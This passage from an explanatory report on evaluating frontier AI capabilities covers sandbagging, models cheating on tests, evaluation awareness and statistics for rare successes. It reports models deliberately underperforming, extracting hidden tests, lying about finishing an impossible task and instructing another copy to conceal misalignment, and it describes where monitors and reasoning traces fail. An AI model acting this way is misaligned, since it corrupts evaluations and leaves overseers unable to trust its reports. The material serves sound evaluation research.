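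After the game, when the answers were known, the researchers ran the missing test on Oak by training it on a single correct demonstration of the task. Its hacking score rose by about 35 points. The method therefore restored full performance in both sandbagging models, although the blinded team had shown this only for Cedar. Both were versions of the same Llama model, and two successes are limited evidence, since a method that worked on only half of such models would succeed on both a quarter of the time.

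### Why recovering an ability is easier than proving it was hidden

Training improved the benign models too. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and a smaller model that the blue team knew to be honest gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. Most models' scores at noughts and crosses rose to nearly 100 per cent because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could repeat the winning moves from the demonstration.

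A model's score can rise after training because it was hiding an ability, was using an ability badly, or has just learned a new skill. These can contribute very different amounts. For Oak, the password added 13 points on the hacking exercises, and training added nearly three times as much. The blue team also kept each model's best version, which would have made the gains of benign models look larger.

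An evaluator who wants a cautious estimate of a model's abilities doesn't need to separate these sources, because the higher score is the safer one to use in every case. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that, for now, developers train models on the tested task to remove any sandbagging rather than rely on detecting it. Detection still matters for deciding how far to trust a model, because hiding an ability is worrying even when the ability itself is harmless.

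### The argument for training on the task itself

Clymer's essay for Redwood Research sets out why this kind of training should work. The evaluator trains the model on some tasks and tests it on others. For this to work, a model that would hold back on the test tasks must also hold back on the training tasks, training must penalise it for doing so, and the penalty must also remove the behaviour from the test tasks.

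The first premise is safest when there are many tasks and the evaluator divides them at random. Clymer gives the example of ten dangerous tasks split into two groups of five, with collusion in the test group. A model that held back only on collusion would never have held back in training. Oak is a real example. Training it on other tasks barely raised its hacking score, whereas one science demonstration raised Cedar's by 17 points. Greenblatt and colleagues did see transfer between subjects, but in models that had hidden their ability in all of those subjects.

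Clymer argues that deliberately underperforming on only some tasks is risky for a model, because one unexpectedly low score among many good ones looks suspicious. Evaluators can notice such a score only if they know what to expect. They have a fair idea for programming, but much less of one for an unfamiliar skill such as fooling a probe.

Training penalises underperformance only if the demonstrations or the marking are good enough. According to Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, good demonstrations guarantee elicitation up to the demonstrator's level or the model's ability to imitate the demonstrator, whichever is lower. If a model trained on a chess grandmaster's moves plays worse than the grandmaster, it probably never could play that well. If it plays equally well, it might have been able to play better before the training, but the demonstrations can't show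 how much better.

Training a model by imitation can also hide an ability that the model would use differently. On RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. Training the agents to work like the experts could make them perform worse.

The imaginary company could pay an engineer to record a month-long project, but nobody can supply a correct demonstration of abilities far beyond human level, as Barnett and Thiergart objected. Clymer notes that people can spend a week preparing an answer that a model produces in five minutes, but this extends the method only somewhat beyond ordinary human performance. In open-ended research, experts may also disagree about what a correct result looks like. Reinforcement learning does not need demonstrations, but someone still has to recognise good work.

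One possible solution is to train on other tasks where good answers are easy to get. The 2026 post *an empirical study of methods for sfting opaque reasoning* tested this on gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model that had been instructed to fail Olympiad mathematics problems. Training on a weaker model's programming answers recovered much of its mathematical performance, but so did training it to talk like a pirate. Both kinds of training made the model worse at following instructions in general, including the instruction to fail. Weakening instruction-following would not help with a model that held back without being told to.

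Clymer supports the last premise, that training removes what it penalises, by arguing that sandbagging needs an extra step of reasoning. Removing that step is a simple change, much like removing a habit of refusing, so it should take few examples. The results for Cedar, Oak and the first password-locked models fit this argument well. The premise is weaker when a model holds back so rarely that doing so barely affects its training score. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that some models can resist reinforcement learning meant to elicit their capabilities.

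### Whether artificial locks are too easy to open

The main objection to all this evidence is that artificially locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons. A password lock is a simple rule, usually added to a finished model, while underperformance that arises naturally could depend on context in far more complicated ways.

Some evidence supports this. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained very small models that had the lock from the start, and these needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, although all of them eventually did. Le and colleagues found that accuracy in one password-locked model stayed low until an internal signal crossed a threshold, then rose sharply. In the pirate experiment, it was hard to train sandbagging models that could withstand even that.

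Artificial locks can also make auditing harder. A model with a trained-in rule does not have to work out when to underperform, so an auditor reading its reasoning may find nothing suspicious.

Clymer replies that if sandbagging is an extra step that training can remove, why a model sandbags should matter little, and a few varied examples of recovering hidden abilities would be fairly strong evidence. The retests don't fully support this. In the table above, fine-tuning all the weights of the Mistral base model gave 58 per cent accuracy with one type of lock and 28 per cent with the other. Clymer also concedes that these tests can only check whether a method recovers abilities up to a level that researchers already know how to reveal.

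Locked models can at least help rule methods out. If artificial locks are the easy case, a method that fails on them is unlikely to work on harder ones. By that standard, an evaluator should not rely on prompting alone, given the auditing game results, or on random noise for locks like those in the table. A failure rules out the method only as the testers ran it, since fine-tuning can fail with four examples and succeed with several hundred.

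The imaginary company could apply the same test to its own procedure. It would choose tasks that resemble the 10 failures but that the model can already do, password-lock a copy of the model on those tasks, and give the copy to engineers who don't have the password. If they recovered only half of the hidden performance, the company would have little reason to treat the original 10 failures as evidence of a limit on the model's ability.

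## What transcripts show about successes and failures

The imaginary company can also read the transcripts of its runs, which often include the model's written reasoning. A transcript may show that the model passed by copying a hidden answer file, or failed because a tool was missing. The company then has to decide how to rescore the run, and for some recent models that decision changes the result by a large factor.

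### How reviewers check a run

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes an evaluation in which a model attempts each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. Language models and keyword searches flag runs that may involve cheating, and staff flag others by hand. Several people then read the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. METR also checks whether the model had enough tokens. A full evaluation takes at least one to two weeks.

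In METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, published in November 2025, a monitor built on GPT-5 scanned 385 runs and flagged 27 as possible cheating. Reviewers confirmed 14 and rescored them as failures, which lowered the model's time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. Nearly half the flags were false alarms, so rescoring every flagged run would have made the model look weaker than it was. The monitor had caught 95 per cent of known cheating by other models. At that rate it would have missed about one case here, but the rate may not hold if GPT-5.1-Codex-Max cheated in unfamiliar ways.

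Reviewers look for other problems too. The table largely follows a list from OpenAI.

| Problem | Typical sign in a transcript | Effect on a capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | The model reads hidden tests or exploits the marking program | Too high |
| Contamination | The model knows details of the task that nobody gave it, or finds the answer online | Too high |
| Refusal | The model declines the task | Too low |
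| Broken task | A file is missing, or the marking program rejects a correct answer | Usually too low, but too high if the fault exposes the answer |
| Sandbagging | The model reasons about how to fail, or makes an uncharacteristic mistake | Too low |
| Evaluation awareness | The model writes that it is probably in a test | Too low if the model then holds back, otherwise little direct effect |

Refusals are usually obvious in a transcript, but memorized answers are much harder to detect because a model can write out a plausible derivation for an answer it remembers from its training data. OpenAI therefore recommends using private or new tasks and testing whether the model can reproduce details of a task before it starts work.

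Searching for broken tasks can bias an evaluation's result. METR read many failed runs by an earlier version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and identified seven problematic tasks, some ambiguous and some requiring tools the agent lacked. Removing these tasks raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR calls this procedure "highly biased" because it looked only at failures, and dropping tasks that a model failed tends to raise its score. GPT-5's time horizon also rose by about 28 per cent, so the broken tasks had not distorted the comparison between the two models.

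When METR dropped the seven tasks and also counted the cheating as success, the estimate reached about 5 hours 15 minutes. These scoring decisions had nearly doubled the estimate for the same model. METR considered even the highest estimate far from concerning, so the decisions did not affect its conclusion in this case.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. METR defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol included exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

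METR calculated the 50 per cent time horizon under three rules.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model could not have succeeded honestly |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining runs are representative |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range of the tasks | Cheating shows the same ability as honest work |

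The imaginary company's results show how a few runs can have such a large effect. Suppose reviewers find that 6 of its 30 passes involved cheating. The success rate is 60 per cent if the company counts them as failures, 71 per cent if it discards them and 75 per cent if it counts them as successes. Those figures are fairly close, but suppose all 6 came from the 8 longest tasks, where the model also had one honest pass and one failure. The success rate on those tasks is then 1 in 8, 1 in 2 or 7 in 8 under the same three rules. For a strong model, the longest tasks largely determine the time horizon, because its success rate falls towards 50 per cent only on those tasks.

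Counting cheating as failure is METR's standard method, so it keeps the estimate comparable with those for earlier models. It also suits anyone who wants to know what work the model will deliver, since a program that only fools the tests is no use to a client who ordered a working one. But the rule can understate what the model is capable of, which safety assessors need to know. A model that cheats on a task it could have done honestly gets no credit for that ability.

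Discarding the runs correctly treats the honest result as unknown. The rule works if the discarded runs would have succeeded without cheating about as often as the remaining runs on similar tasks. That is doubtful, because a model may be more likely to cheat when honest work is going badly. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding the runs also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

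When the concern is dangerous capability, evaluators might reasonably count cheating as success. Finding and exploiting a flaw in a test environment takes skill, which is relevant to hacking, and a high estimate is the cautious one for a safety claim. But counting it assumes either that the model could have done the task honestly or that the real task has a similar flaw. The second assumption fails for the company's month-long software project, which has no hidden answer file to copy.

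METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest. The two lower figures still count any cheating that reviewers missed as success. METR also regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Only the lowest figure is below 16 hours, and its interval extends well above that limit. The amount of cheating probably depends on the prompts in the scaffold and the exact wording of each task, so another evaluator could get different results from the same model.

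METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, because other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities together suggested that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. This is a reasonable fallback, but the scores came from the developer, and a trend in earlier models cannot rule out that a new model is an exception. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

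GPT-5.4 is an intermediate case. According to OpenAI, its successes would have given a time horizon of roughly 13 hours, but METR's reviewers found cheating in some of them, and the corrected estimate was about 6 hours. More than half of the first estimate therefore depended on runs that broke the rules. For the same reason as with GPT-5.6 Sol, 6 hours may not be the limit of what the model can do without cheating.

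The most generous scoring of cheating gave a result about 1.4 times the strictest for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, about 2 times for GPT-5.4 and at least 24 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. As models approach the limit of the test suite, fewer tasks are hard enough to be informative and each disputed run on those tasks has more influence, so the rise in this ratio does not measure a growing tendency to cheat. To learn what a model can do without cheating, an evaluator would do better to close the loopholes and run the tasks again. This takes time, and the model may find new loopholes, but the evaluator can then observe the missing result instead of assuming it.

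### A sandbagging test that the model often recognised

Transcripts are less useful for detecting sandbagging, because a deliberate mistake can look like an ordinary one. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, instead gives a model a reason to fail and compares its performance with and without that reason. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal.

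GPT-5.5 did not sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when Apollo put it in a situation where high scores might lead developers to remove an ability or block the model's release. OpenAI's system card reports that it scored 99.6 per cent on a test that gave it an incentive to score below 50 per cent, and 100 per cent on both versions of another test. It was the first OpenAI model in Apollo's evaluations not to sandbag on any of these tasks.

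However, in 52 per cent of the samples where the model had an incentive to fail the first test, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. In some of these samples, the model called the test a "sandbagging/deception eval". Without the incentive, 0 per cent of samples showed such signs of suspicion.

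The scores are strong evidence that GPT-5.5 can answer those questions and did not hold back in that setting, but weaker evidence of what it would do if it believed the threat was real. The 0 per cent figure suggests that the incentive, rather than the questions, revealed that this was a test. This is hard to fix, because making the incentive clearer also makes the test easier to recognise.

The model also performed well in the remaining 48 per cent of samples, where it showed little or no sign of suspicion. Even if all the wrong answers came from these samples, its accuracy in them would be about 99 per cent, assuming that each sample counts equally. If a lack of written suspicion reliably meant a lack of suspicion, this would be strong evidence against the idea that the model behaved well only because it recognised the test.

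Good results on sandbagging tests don't show that a model is honest in general. Apollo also gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, and the model lied about completing it in 29 per cent of samples, compared with 7 per cent for GPT-5.4.

A model can recognise that it is being tested and still misunderstand the test. The news site Forkast reported on an Apollo test in which GPT-5.6 tried to game a sandbagging assessment. In about 70 per cent of the samples where it did so, the model was completely wrong about what the test measured. A model that misunderstands a test could distort its score in either direction, so evaluators cannot correct for evaluation awareness by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

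### How much reasoning traces reveal

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. It is faithful if it includes the considerations that drive the answer. Evaluators need to know how often traces are faithful before they treat a trace without suspicious reasoning as evidence of an honest attempt.

METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an experiment with questions that models could not feasibly answer without a clue. The experiment tested whether an automated monitor could detect from a model's trace that the model had used the clue. When the model needed written reasoning to use it, the trace almost always contained enough information for the monitor to detect this. Detection was more reliable when the reasoning was more complex.

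This makes traces most useful for catching elaborate behaviour, such as working out how to extract a hidden test suite. They are less useful for simple decisions that a model could make without writing anything down, which may include choosing a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question or noticing a test. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR mostly agreed with Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. But it thought the model could have learned through reinforcement learning to recognise evaluations, or to leave out misaligned goals, without reasoning about either in writing.

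The monitors are also imperfect when the transcript does contain evidence. METR's sandbagging monitor caught 79 per cent of artificial examples. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation it scanned 51 runs and flagged 7, all of them false alarms. If it caught real cases at the same rate and the runs were independent, finding none in 51 would still be compatible with sandbagging in up to about 7 per cent of runs, at the 95 per cent confidence level. If the model sandbagged without writing about it, the result would place no limit on how often it did so. Some traces also contained odd phrases such as "code illusions", which make the model's reasoning harder to follow.

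Reviewers should therefore check what a model did as well as what it wrote. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in environments that offer tempting shortcuts. When automated graders marked some runs as cheating, peralice at first suspected a fault in the graders, because the model's explanations seemed honest. But the explanations gave slightly different numbers from those in the code, and the differences materially changed what the solution did. These explanations were claims about the model's solutions rather than private reasoning, but a reviewer who read only them would have passed the runs.

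Researchers can also change what the model believes and see whether its behaviour changes, which works even if the trace leaves out the real reason. Peralice added a sentence to one environment saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. Peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The sentence might also have worked as a hint to follow the rules, so a useful control would be to ask the model to follow them without mentioning a test.

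### Questions only the developer can answer

How far a trace can be trusted depends partly on how the developer trained the model. If training penalised a model for writing about cheating, the model may still cheat but no longer write about it. An outside evaluator who receives only the finished model cannot see whether this happened.

METR addresses this with an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions it asks the developer to confirm or deny. In the version it sent to Anthropic in 2025, METR asked whether training had silently reduced a relevant capability, whether the developer had rewarded or punished the content of the reasoning traces, and whether anyone had seen the model sandbag during training. METR also asked about elicitation, including whether it had enough access to match the best performance seen inside the company. OpenAI gave similar assurances for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR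 said it had not independently verified them and assumed they were true.

Anthropic first said that it had put negligible training pressure on its model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report. Asking for details uncovered a mistake that METR could not have found by testing the model, but the case also shows that a developer's first answer can be wrong even when the company is cooperating.

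METR asked Anthropic to let it interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, and to let staff read the completed checklist internally. Either step could expose a false answer. METR had completed only one interview when it published the review, and it found no substantial inconsistencies. The public cannot make its own comparison because METR could not publish the answers.

Developer information has since become central to some assessments. METR (2026) based its preliminary view of Claude Mythos 5.1 primarily on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, and on background information about trends and earlier models. It supplemented this with a small set of its own tests. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) relied mainly on one of its own tasks and answers from a questionnaire and an interview. In both cases,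 Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

METR had more independence in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* because the four participating companies had no right to approve the public report. They could still redact private information, or withdraw silently before approving any of that information for publication. If companies with worse evidence are more likely to withdraw, published assessments will make the industry look better than it is. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

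These assurances are still better than none, because employees and later investigators can contradict a specific written answer about training pressure. But an evaluator should not count an assurance as independent confirmation of a benchmark score when both came from the same company.

### Whether visible misbehaviour is reassuring

Besides GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, METR knew of internal incidents that OpenAI had reported to it, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such overt misbehaviour, because this suggested that the company would also catch worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. METR said it could become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection.

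At first sight, no evidence could count against this argument, since misbehaviour is reassuring and good behaviour is worrying. It makes more sense as a claim about two separate quantities:

v = m × d,

where v is the rate of misbehaviour that monitors detect, m is the true rate and d is the share that they catch. Suppose v falls from 20 to 2 per cent. The model may have improved, with m falling from 20 to 2 per cent while monitors caught everything. Or m may have stayed at 20 per cent while d fell from 100 to 10 per cent. The detected rate is the same in both cases, so evaluators need separate evidence about d.

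Visible cheating provides some of that evidence, but mainly about cheating. A model has more reason to hide an attempt to gain power than a shortcut in a programming test, so monitors could catch most of the shortcuts and few of the power-seeking attempts. METR's case is stronger because OpenAI did not train against the reasoning traces, which reduced the pressure on the model to hide its intentions there. The case would weaken if a serious incident that the monitors had missed were discovered another way, or if researchers planted examples of both kinds of behaviour and the monitors caught only the cheating.

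*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat during complex tasks. The models could be cheating less or hiding it better, because training against the cheating a developer catches rewards both, as METR had warned in its review of Anthropic's risk report.

Anthropic's main evidence against hidden cheating in Claude Opus 4 was that mentions of cheating in the model's reasoning had declined at the same rate as cheating in its code. Anthropic argued that the mentions should have declined faster if the model were learning to hide its intentions. METR replied that it was not obvious what relative rate to expect. The comparison also covered only the cheating that Anthropic had caught, and evidence against hidden cheating would need to account for cheating it had missed.

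Repeated testing during training can create a similar problem without any deliberate attempt to hide misbehaviour. *nostalgebraist's shortform* raises the concern that a developer runs the same evaluations on many versions of a model, uses the results to guide training and releases a version once it passes enough of them. The released version is then bound to pass most of the tests, so passing is weaker evidence that it will behave well elsewhere. A July 2026 paper listed in Apollo Research's *Scheming research* found that the reinforcement learning that developers use in production makes models more inclined to do whatever they believe a grader will reward. Such a model could behave very well wherever it expected a grader.

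On peralice's unfinished benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs on average, compared with about 30 per cent for the next-lowest model, Claude Opus 5.5. But it also cheated on a task from an established programming benchmark whose flaws had not been planted as a trap. These results are consistent with a model behaving better when it thinks it is being tested, though the lower rate may reflect both less cheating overall and better recognition of traps.

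Further tests could help show which explanation is right. We would have less reason to think models have learned to hide their cheating if monitors still caught planted cases at the old rate, if people who inspected the code found no more cheating than the monitors did, and if telling a model about a test made no difference. We would have less reason to think models have improved if cheating reappeared in unfamiliar environments, or if inspections of real work found cheating that the models' explanations had concealed.

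An outside evaluator can run only some of these tests on a finished model. METR says that a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot establish whether models are merely getting better at evading a company's monitoring, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* therefore proposes examining a developer's internal incidents and whether its training may have suppressed evidence of worse misalignment. The developer would have to share records of those incidents and of what it rewarded and penalised in training.

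## Estimating success on tasks no model has completed

Suppose the imaginary company improves its scaffold, raises the token budget and finds no sign of sandbagging or faulty marking in the transcripts. The model still fails one of the 40 tasks, so the engineers run that task 60 more times, and it fails every time. The observed success rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher, and the company needs to know how much higher.

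### What 60 failures rule out

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent. For more than about 30 attempts, this bound is close to 3/n, so 60 failures are consistent with a success rate of up to about 5 per cent. The textbook confidence interval doesn't work here because its width shrinks to zero as the observed rate approaches zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. The 95 per cent Wilson interval for 0 successes in 60 attempts runs from 0 to 6 per cent.

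An attacker may need only one success. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts, which researchers call pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 5 per cent, another 60 attempts have a 95 per cent chance of producing a success. If p is only 0.1 per cent, 1,000 attempts still have a 63 per cent chance. At the $10 per run that AISI reported for its hacking exercises, those 1,000 attempts would cost about $10,000. To show that an attacker with 1,000 attempts has less than a 1 per cent chance of success, the company would need about 300,000 failures.

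Rare outcomes appear with enough samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. When the model always chose its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of them. After 10,000 random samples per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent. The experiment measured how reliably a model refuses rather than what it can do, but the same arithmetic applies to rare successes on a task.

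The pass@k formula assumes independent attempts. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that when attempts have something in common, the chance of at least one success is lower than the formula predicts. Suppose the 5 per cent rate arises because the model always succeeds on one software configuration in twenty and never succeeds on the others. Then 60 attempts on one randomly chosen configuration have a 5 per cent chance of at least one success, not the 95 per cent the formula predicts. The formula's estimate can also be too low, for example if the agent learns from its earlier attempts. The 3/n bound holds only for the scaffold and token budget the company tested.

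### Splitting the task into stages

Nobody can run a long task 300,000 times, so evaluators look for information in partial successes. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways to do this in 2024, the milestone method and expert best-of-N. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) later compared both methods' estimates with observed success rates.

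The milestone method splits a task into stages that the agent must pass in order. To set up a Bitcoin wallet, for example, the agent has to download the software, create the wallet and generate an address. Evaluators start the agent many times at each stage, with the earlier stages already done, and multiply the success rates:

P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁),

where P(M₂ | M₁) is the chance of passing the second stage after passing the first.

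Testing each stage separately makes better use of the same effort than running the whole task. If a task has two stages that each succeed 1 time in 20, the whole task succeeds 1 time in 400. In 100 full runs, about 95 stop at the first stage and provide no data on the second, and there is a 78 per cent chance of seeing no full success. Testing each stage 100 times takes roughly the same effort. *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods*, a longer account by Højmark's team, reports a simulation in which testing the stages separately cut the variance of the estimate 9.5-fold.

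The formula is exact if the evaluator has the right conditional probabilities, but prepared starts can give the wrong ones. For example, suppose an agent attempts a five-stage task. In half of its runs it adopts a sound approach and passes each stage with probability 0.8. In the other half it adopts a bad approach and fails every stage it attempts. The true success rate is 0.5 × 0.8⁵, or about 16 per cent. If evaluators test the stages separately and the agent chooses its approach afresh each time, it passes each stage in 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 per cent, of tests. Multiplying the five pass rates gives 0.4⁵, or about 1 per cent. This estimate is one-sixteenth of the true rate because it counts the risk of a bad approach five times, although the agent chooses its approach only once in a real run.

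Starting each later stage from a real run that passed the earlier ones would fix this. The later stages would then inherit the sound approach and succeed 80 per cent of the time, so multiplying the stages' success rates would give the correct 16 per cent. The example is simplified, but *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, concludes that runs do tend to split this way, either going fine or derailing badly. It calls independent errors at each step a useful null model rather than an established law.

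### Letting an expert choose the steps

If the agent never passes some stage, multiplying the observed pass rates gives an estimate of zero. Phuong and colleagues then use expert best-of-N. At each step the model proposes N possible actions, the evaluators sort them from most to least probable, and a human expert picks the first one likely to make progress. If the expert picks the i-th proposal, the evaluators multiply the estimated chance of success by 1/(i(i + 1)). Picking the first proposal halves the estimate, and picking the third divides it by 12.

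These factors are unrelated to how often the model would have taken a useful step by itself. If every proposal would work, the correct factor is 1, but the method still uses at most ½. Ten trivial steps therefore divide the estimate by at least 1,024, even though they barely affect the agent's real chance of success.

Højmark and colleagues point out that the method resembles importance sampling, in which researchers sample from an altered process that produces the rare event more often, then weight each sample by its probability under the original process divided by its probability under the altered one. Angell and colleagues used such weights to estimate how often models give harmful answers, and matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could calculate both probabilities because both processes were language models, but the probability of a human expert's choices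 is hard to calculate.

If experts can't help either, Phuong and colleagues estimate the model's chance of success as the probability that it would write out one particular human solution. The estimate ignores every other solution, so it is only a lower bound and may be many orders of magnitude too low.

### Comparing the estimates with observed success

Højmark and colleagues tested the methods on ten tasks with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, using 100 full runs and 100 tests per stage. They chose tasks with a natural order, which favours the milestone method. The table shows results for five of the ten tasks, in per cent. A run counts as a success if its final answer was correct.

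| Task | Observed success | Milestone estimate | Milestone upper limit | Expert best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify and rerun a small program | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Calculate with a Fibonacci number | 29 | 25 | 33 | 2 |
| Follow puzzles through folders | 79 | 39 | 48 | 0.4 |
| Work out quantities of freon | 91 | 56 | 65 | 0.2 |
| Keep doubling a number | 96 | 95 | 97 | 0.4 |

Expert best-of-N estimates were far too low on nearly every task and hardly tracked the observed success rates. The estimate for the doubling task, which the model almost always completed, was 0.4 per cent.

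The milestone method did better. When only runs that passed every milestone in order counted as successes, the observed rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5 per cent interval on one of the ten tasks. When any run with a correct final answer counted, it fell outside on seven, and the estimate was too low each time. Agents had skipped stages, guessed intermediate answers or found unplanned routes. One solved a problem in marathons per hour when the milestone was in kilometres per hour. The second comparison is the relevant one for safety, because an attacker wouldn't care how an agent reached the answer.

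On nine tasks, the milestone estimate was too low by a factor of about two at most. On the small program, the only task with a success rate below 25 per cent, it was too low by a factor of about 30. The study therefore provides little evidence about the rare successes for which evaluators need these methods. The researchers chose easier tasks because measuring a very low success rate directly costs too much.

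The estimate for the small program also depended heavily on the prepared start. Only 7 of 100 attempts passed the first stage, all with poor work, and the second stage began from that work. When the researchers substituted a human-written start, the estimate rose from 0.1 to 4.3 per cent. They treated 1 per cent as the true rate under the strict marking, but that figure comes from one success in 100 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03 to 5 per cent.

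Højmark's team proposed replacing expert best-of-N with the Expert Completion Ratio. At each step, the expert estimates the success rate as the share of proposed actions that would make progress, then continues from the best one. Its estimates were much more accurate (98 per cent for the doubling task), although it gave only 24 per cent for freon. The method assumes that an agent never recovers from an unhelpful action, which becomes less plausible as models get better at correcting themselves.

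### When prepared starts are too helpful

Later work has found large errors in the other direction. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites SWE-Milestone, a software benchmark on which agents score about 80 per cent or higher when they start each milestone from a clean copy of the code, but at most 38 per cent when they have to build on their own earlier work. On another benchmark, ChainSWE, average accuracy per bug falls from 58.9 to 36.5 per cent when agents inherit their own changes instead of correct code.

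An agent's mistakes can damage the code it has to work on. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models also became more likely to err after seeing their own earlier errors, and that larger models were no less affected. The Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not have this problem, so a correction for this effect based on older models could be wrong for newer ones.

Peng and colleagues suggest reporting the mismatch as

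Γ = log(P_expected / P_observed),

where P_expected is the product of the stage rates and P_observed is the success rate of full runs. If an agent makes each of four repairs 80 per cent of the time, the product is 41 per cent. If it completes all four in only 10 per cent of full runs, Γ is about 1.4, a fourfold shortfall. An evaluator can't calculate Γ for a task that no model has completed. The company could calculate it on similar tasks that its model sometimes completes, but would then have to assume that the harder task has a similar gap.

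### How many attempts a clean sheet covers

Evaluators sometimes see no success at any stage. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calls this record a clean sheet and shows that its value depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Suppose a task has k stages, each with a small success rate p, and the agent may make B attempts at individual stages. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, its chance of finishing is about B·pᵏ. If it keeps the stages it has passed, the chance is about (Bp)ᵏ/k!, which grows much faster with B.

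Phuong and colleagues had published such a record for a task called "Implement paper". Two Gemini 1.0 models each failed all ten runs at each of four stages. From this record, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts an agent could make while they could still be 97.5 per cent confident that its chance of finishing was at most 1 per cent. They found that it could make at least 169 attempts if failure restarts the task, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

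At that confidence level, forty failures are still compatible with a success rate of 8.8 per cent at every stage. At that rate, an agent that kept its progress between attempts would have a more than 99.9 per cent chance of finishing within 169 attempts.

It is realistic to assume that a patient attacker could keep an agent's progress between attempts. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a system for collecting training data that does this. Whenever the agent passes a milestone, the system saves the agent's workspace and notes, then launches new attempts from that point.

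Even the figure of 10 assumes that the agent does no better from states it reaches by itself than from the prepared ones, and that no hidden factor links the stages. The test cannot check either assumption. If success at all four stages depends only on whether the agent understands the task, the forty failures are consistent with an 8.8 per cent chance of completing the whole task in one attempt. If the stages are independent, the corresponding figure is 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 17,000. Almost all of that apparent precision comes from multiplying the rates rather than from the forty runs.

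### Extrapolating from many attempts

When a model solves some tasks only occasionally, evaluators can try to predict how many more it would solve with further attempts. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that the share of tasks solved at least once often follows a simple curve. As *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes it, the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power of the number of attempts:

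−log(pass@k) ≈ C·k⁻ᵃ,

where pass@k is now an average over tasks and C and a are constants fitted to the data.

A power law is surprising at first, because the chance of still failing a single task after k attempts is (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* explains it by the mixture of difficulties. Repeated attempts soon deal with the easier tasks, and the average then depends on the hardest ones. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives the derivation. If the density of tasks with success rate p is close to c·p^(α−1) when p is small, then for large k

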